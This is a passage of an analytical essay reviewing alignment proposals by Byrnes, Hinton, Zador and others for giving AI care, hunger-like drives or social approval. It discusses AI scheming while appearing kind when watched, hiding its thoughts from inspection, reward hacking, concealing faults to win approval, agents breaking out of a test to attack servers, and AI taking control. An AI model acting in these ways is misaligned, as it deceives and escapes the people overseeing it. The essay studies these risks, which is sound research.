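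*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* argues that a model could not learn from human text how to keep learning. Byrnes gives the example of a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who spent a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. He says the model would know the theory and the mistakes beginners make, but would not have acquired the process people use to make sense of a subject that nobody has studied before.

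Developers could instead keep updating a model's weights with its own discoveries. But the updates would also include the model's mistakes, and Byrnes expects these to build up unless something selects the good ideas. Whatever does the selecting acts as an objective. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), he argues that enough training on such an objective would dilute the niceness the model got from human text.

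To illustrate Byrnes's point, suppose each round of updates replaces 1% of what shaped the model's character. After 500 rounds, pretraining's share would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. One critic answers that developers could include training in good character in every round. If it made up 5% of each round, its share would approach 5% instead of zero. The critic adds that a model, like a person, can reinforce its existing values by interpreting new experience in light of them. The critic has shown that dilution is not inevitable, but neither calculation is enough to predict how the model would behave, because a small share of training might determine the most important choices or might be overridden whenever it conflicts with the main objective.

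Another critic suggested that selection could favour sincere kindness, as it apparently did in human evolution. The critic argued that pretending to care about your friends is hard work, that people are good at spotting it, and that overseers can inspect an AI much more closely than friends can inspect one another. Byrnes thinks that lying tires us more emotionally than mentally, and that a clever, ruthless AI could act as a kind one would whenever someone might be watching. He also points out that evolution selected among many reward functions, while AI developers usually write just one, because repeating a large training run millions of times would cost too much.

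Byrnes is less convincing about whether inspecting models would help. He says that if developers found scheming inside a model, retraining from scratch would only produce another schemer, and training the model not to show the warning sign would teach it to hide its thoughts. The first claim assumes that nearly every training run of this kind produces a schemer, which is what he is trying to prove. If only some runs did, developers could keep the models that passed inspection.

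The sealed world may also be the wrong test. The mathematical results of 2026 fail it, since people set the problems and provided the background knowledge, but an AI could take over most research and much of the economy without being able to rebuild civilisation from nothing. One reader of *Sympathy for both sides* thinks language models might satisfy the companies that build AI, or remove the competitive pressure to build anything more dangerous.

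Another reader expects language models to help build their own successors. If they do this gradually, they might discover how to give a brain-like AI good motives before anyone builds one. Or they might invent the brain-like AI first, which would leave people less time to solve the problem Byrnes describes.

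## Proposals to build care, hunger or social approval into AI

If nobody knows how to write a reward that would make an AI kind, engineers could try copying one from animals. Geoffrey Hinton wants AI to have something like a mother's care for her baby. Anthony Zador suggests learning from hunger, and Steven Byrnes has drafted a design based on human social drives. All three proposals use the brain as a design to copy, so they don't depend on any claim about what today's AI systems want.

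A proposal to build a brain mechanism such as care or hunger into AI can work even if AI systems don't already resemble brains, but it must meet three requirements. Someone must be able to specify the mechanism, it must work without a body and an evolutionary history, and it must keep working as the AI becomes more capable. George de Mestral met similar requirements when he invented Velcro after examining the burrs that stuck to his dog. Fabric didn't have to resemble a burr already, but he had to understand how the hooks held on, make them without a plant, and get them to bear more than the weight of a seed. Flapping wings fail the third requirement, since they carry a sparrow but nobody has built an airliner that flaps. If each requirement had a 50% chance of being met, given that the ones before it were, the design would have a one in eight chance of succeeding.

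### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton proposed building nurturing instincts into AI in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work. The only example he could cite of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, as Fortune (2025) reported. He said he didn't know how engineers could build in such instincts.

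Hinton was still making the argument in autumn 2026. In September he told the *Atlantic*, in an interview that Ma summarises, that we may be safer if a more intelligent AI's main concern is our well-being. In October, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he said that we should make AI systems "really care about us" and that otherwise "we're toast" (EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026)). That month he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin's *'We're creating alien beings'* (2026)).

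In mice, pregnancy hormones prepare the mother's brain to care for pups, and much of that care depends on a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. In 2014 Zheng Wu and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard killed these neurons in mice of both sexes, and the animals largely stopped looking after pups. When the researchers activated the neurons in males without young, which normally attack pups, the males groomed the pups instead. The laboratory later found that one branch of this circuit controls grooming and another controls how much effort a mouse will make to reach a pup.

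Parental changes in the brain don't require pregnancy. Handley (2026), in *Los padres también desarrollan un "cerebro parental"*, describes brain scans of new fathers that showed rapid changes in regions involved in emotion, attention and planning. The changes depended largely on how much hands-on care the fathers gave. This is mildly encouraging for Hinton's proposal, because it suggests that practice can produce some of the same effects as hormones. But the fathers' practice acted on a mammal's brain, which an AI would lack.

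Hinton hasn't said what the reward would be. A crying baby distresses its parents, so developers could similarly penalize the AI whenever people show distress. The AI could avoid the penalty by comforting them, but also by sedating them or looking away. A mouse's parenting circuit avoids some of these shortcuts because it drives particular actions, such as carrying a pup back to the nest. No similar list of actions would amount to caring for eight billion people who disagree about what they want.

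Maternal care is also selective. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within a few hours of birth and butts other lambs away, even if they are starving. An AI with this kind of care might protect its developer's customers, or one country's citizens, at everyone else's expense. Care can also fail altogether. Mice sometimes kill their own pups, and in 19th-century Europe poor parents left large numbers of babies at foundling homes, where many died. Yann LeCun, who welcomed Hinton's idea, pointed out that the parenting instinct often extends to the young of other species. The instinct is also easy to exploit. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues found that cats asking for food add a cry to their purr at a pitch similar to a baby's, and that people find this purr more urgent.

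Even reliable care wouldn't leave people in charge. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but she decides when it sleeps and takes dangerous objects away even when it objects. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton seems to accept part of the problem, since he told the *Atlantic* that an AI much smarter than us will often take control simply because that is how to get things done. Carlsmith would rather have AI that follows instructions safely, which doesn't require a mother's motives. Hinton proposes maternal care because he thinks obedience can't last, but he hasn't shown that care would last longer.

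At Starmus he asked whether a protective disposition would survive in a system that can rewrite its own code. Bostrom's reasoning about goals partly answers this. An AI that cares about people can foresee that they would be worse off if it stopped caring, so it has a reason to keep that part of its code. Most parents would likewise refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children. But an AI whose care was badly specified would have the same reason to keep the flawed version, and an AI that wants to preserve a trait could still damage it by mistake when rewriting its code.

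Nobody has built or tested an artificial maternal instinct in the kind of system Hinton has in mind. His proposal consists of a goal and an example from nature, and so far it meets none of the three requirements for a design.

### Zador's lesson from hunger

Zador's essay *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026) opens with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company's servers, although some had recognised that this was wrong. Zador says they knew but did not care, and he defines both words by what a researcher could check. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact affects its behaviour.

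These definitions fit the experiments on emotion vectors well. Reading a representation out of a model shows what information the model has, and steering the representation shows whether it affects what the model does. But the definition of caring is too broad. It counts an agent as caring about harm if the harm changes its behaviour, which includes an agent that conceals an act because the act is harmful. A safe system would also have to want to avoid harm.

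Zador argues that animals have a small set of wants that durably control a much larger cognitive system, whereas a language model's training in good behaviour comes at the end and is superficial and easy to remove. This is consistent with his 2019 view that intelligence doesn't supply its own goals, which implies that someone has to put them in.

Hunger shows how a small mechanism can strongly influence behavior. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin and an empty stomach releases ghrelin, and both act on the hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. In a 2011 experiment by Aponte and colleagues, switching on about 800 of these neurons, out of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain, was enough to make the mouse eat voraciously. Other laboratories have found that active hunger neurons make mice take more risks for food and respond less to lasting pain.

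In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Hunger is also easy to remove with the right tools. In 2005 Serge Luquet and colleagues killed the neurons that drive hunger in adult mice, and the mice stopped eating. Mice normally keep their hunger because they can't reach those neurons and nobody else does. A drive modelled on hunger might therefore withstand an AI's own reasoning, or pressure from other agents, but a person who can edit the weights could still remove it.

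One can write hunger as a reward. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a theory in which an animal gets reward for bringing its body closer to a set point. With a single bodily quantity h and a set point h*, a simple version is

r = |h* − h(t)| − |h* − h(t + 1)|

If the set point is 10 and the animal is at 4, a meal worth 6 earns a reward of 6. A meal worth 12 earns nothing, because it takes the animal to 16, which is as far from the set point as 4. This is attractive for AI safety because the want is satisfied at the set point, whereas a system that maximises something always gains from having more of it.

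However, a capable AI with a want that is easy to satisfy could still gather resources to make sure it can satisfy that want for a thousand years. People who are full still plan for future hunger, and although each person eats a limited amount, people farm more than a third of the world's land.

It's also unclear what h would measure. An animal's body tracks its energy stores with chemical signals that the animal cannot change just by thinking. There is no such signal for harm to people, so developers would need a detector that recognises harm in emails, code and conversations, and a clever system might learn to fool it.

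The biggest weakness of hunger as a model is that people can override it. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981 for a political cause. Millions of people take drugs such as semaglutide to reduce their appetite, and sweeteners give them the taste of sugar without the energy. Zador's supporters could reply that such cases are exceptions and most diets fail, or that a hunger striker has a competing want, which designers could leave out of an AI. Both replies have some force, but a mouse can't override its hunger in any of these ways. Humans understand hunger better than any other species and have found the most ways around it, which is a bad sign for using a similar mechanism to control systems cleverer than we are.

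Researchers have trained simulated robots with rewards based on set points, and the robots learned to look after their simulated bodies. This shows that the mechanism can work in software, but not that a desire for human safety would keep controlling a large language model's behavior, which Zador's argument requires.

### Whether a drive needs a living body

The philosopher Kiefer thinks no proposal of this kind can succeed on ordinary computers. In *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), he argues that only living agents generate their actions from within, because their thinking can't be separated from the physical processes that keep them alive. He says a simulated agent therefore has no true motivation, and he expects this to lead to failures such as reward hacking.

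The prediction is poor evidence for the theory, because living agents hack their rewards too. The rats that pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains had bodies to maintain and neglected them. Kiefer may be right that a program can't desire anything in his full sense. But safety depends on whether an internal state reliably steers the system's choices, and the steering experiments show that software can contain states that influence choices. His argument is a better reason to doubt that an AI mother would feel anything for us than to doubt that it would protect us.

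### How an innate circuit could respond to a learned idea

The body has sensors for hunger, but social drives depend on concepts that genes could not specify in advance. In Asterisk, the neuroscience and AI researcher Adam Marblestone gives the example of making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist you admire. You feel shame, which he attributes largely to innate circuits in the brain's steering subsystem, but those circuits have no concept of a scientist. Marblestone believes AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected the signals that drive learning, so he wants neuroscientists to find out how the brain gets innate circuits to respond to such concepts.

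Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem on the basis of what the learning subsystem is currently thinking. In its simplest form, such a predictor adds up active concepts xᵢ with weights wᵢ and corrects the weights by its error:

p = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, Δwᵢ = η(s − p)xᵢ

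Suppose an innate circuit makes a child wince (s = 1) at an angry face, and her friend looks angry each time she breaks a promise. With η = 0.5, the weight on "breaking a promise" rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 over three broken promises. Just thinking of breaking a promise then predicts most of a wince, and the innate circuit can respond to this prediction even though it can detect only faces.

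Marblestone cites several findings that are consistent with this account. Dopamine neurons in young songbirds signal whether a note came out closer to the tutor's song or further from it, so a brain can compute a reward by comparing its own performance with a memory. The signal weakens when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of their learning centre. Dulac's laboratory has traced a circuit for something like loneliness to the mouse hypothalamus. These results make it more likely that brains use many specialised rewards and that some social needs start in the steering subsystem, but none identifies a Thought Assessor for friendship or shame.

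He says the framework could turn Hinton's "wacky-sounding" idea into a research programme. For example, scientists could compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to see which signals lead to care. He expects this to need very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He also warns that even a perfect account of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence, and that it may be of little use if language models are enough. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) still doubts that they will be.

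### Byrnes's design for social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that the programmers of a ruthless, brain-like AI have asked him what reward function to write. He would keep two human drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out the two that make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights. He has low expectations and describes the aim as finding plans that are "doomed" as opposed to "super-doomed".

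His design has three requirements. The AI needs concepts of human emotions that programmers can locate and label. It has to use those concepts when it thinks about people, which he would encourage by rewarding it for paying attention to faces and voices. Those thoughts then have to trigger the two rewards. The AI could develop sympathy by watching videos of people, but to develop a desire for approval it would need live conversations in which people react to what it does. Programmers could choose whom it admires.

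Byrnes leans towards letting an AI form emotion concepts by observing people, then finding those concepts with interpretability tools and using them as a reward. Only the emotion concepts have much experimental support. Sofroniew and colleagues found them in Claude but did not use them as a reward. Rewarding an AI for *representing* people as happy would also give it a reason to avoid noticing when they aren't. Byrnes notes that people sometimes shut out another person's suffering in the same way, because it feels better. He also worries that an AI could attribute feelings to things that have none, and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

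Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because an AI that wanted people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes therefore relies on Approval Reward to make the AI respect what people want. He argues that sympathy would overwhelm everything else if it were very strong and do nothing if it were very weak, so some strength in between should work, but he concedes that nobody knows what that strength is.

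Another problem is that the right setting may change as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose the AI adds its approval score to half its sympathy score.

| Plan | Sympathy | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Drug everyone, with today's drugs | 9 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Drug everyone, with drugs a superintelligence could invent | 81 | −5 | 35.5 |

The setting is safe until the AI finds a way to produce far more pleasure. Capping sympathy, much as eating enough satisfies hunger, would help. If sympathy stopped counting above 9, drugging everyone would never score more than −0.5. The cap would not protect against an AI that is wrong about what pleases people.

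Approval has its own weakness, since people can win it by deceiving others. In the earlier example of lift inspection, one system got 4 extra points for doing what the people it admired would approve of, even if they never found out. Suppose it instead gets those points when they *believe* it did so. If 5% of lifts are checked, concealing a fault earns an average of 10.8 points (7 plus 95% of 4), while reporting it earns 9, so the extra points no longer keep the system honest. Byrnes expects "coming across as honest" to be easier for an AI to learn than honesty, because people react immediately to how it comes across.

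Byrnes sets out the problem of power as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught, and that a superintelligence could make getting caught almost impossible. The example of the child's promises shows how that could matter. If she breaks one and her friend never finds out, s is 0 and the weight falls from 0.875 to about 0.44. After a few more like it, she would hardly wince. Programmers could stop the weight from changing, but then the AI couldn't extend its scruples to new kinds of promise.

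The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they can't deceive or brainwash. Byrnes notices that he minds lying even when the other person wouldn't care, and that he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he's right. He concludes that pride in being honest can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. His evidence is mostly introspection and a few examples. He thinks Lee Kuan Yew, for instance, stayed fairly humble through decades in power in Singapore, though other rulers with that much power became tyrants.

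Byrnes prefers to create such pride by starting from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire others who love it. An AI that innately disliked confusion might likewise come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being truthful itself. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". This answers the objection about deception better than Approval Reward alone, since such an AI would tell people things they didn't want to hear. But a love of understanding doesn't guarantee honesty with others, since plenty of people who are passionate about finding things out keep the results to themselves.

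He admits that the plan looks convoluted and that he would never have thought of it without the human example. He is also unsure how the step from enjoyment to pride works in people, which he says may depend on some kind of cross-talk between thoughts. His proposal is the most detailed of the three, which makes its gaps easier to see. Nobody has built an AI with these drives, and the brain-like AI they are meant for does not exist. Researchers could still test parts of the design on small agents now. They could train one group on what observers believe and another on what observers would think if they knew everything, then stop checking on both groups and compare how often they lie.
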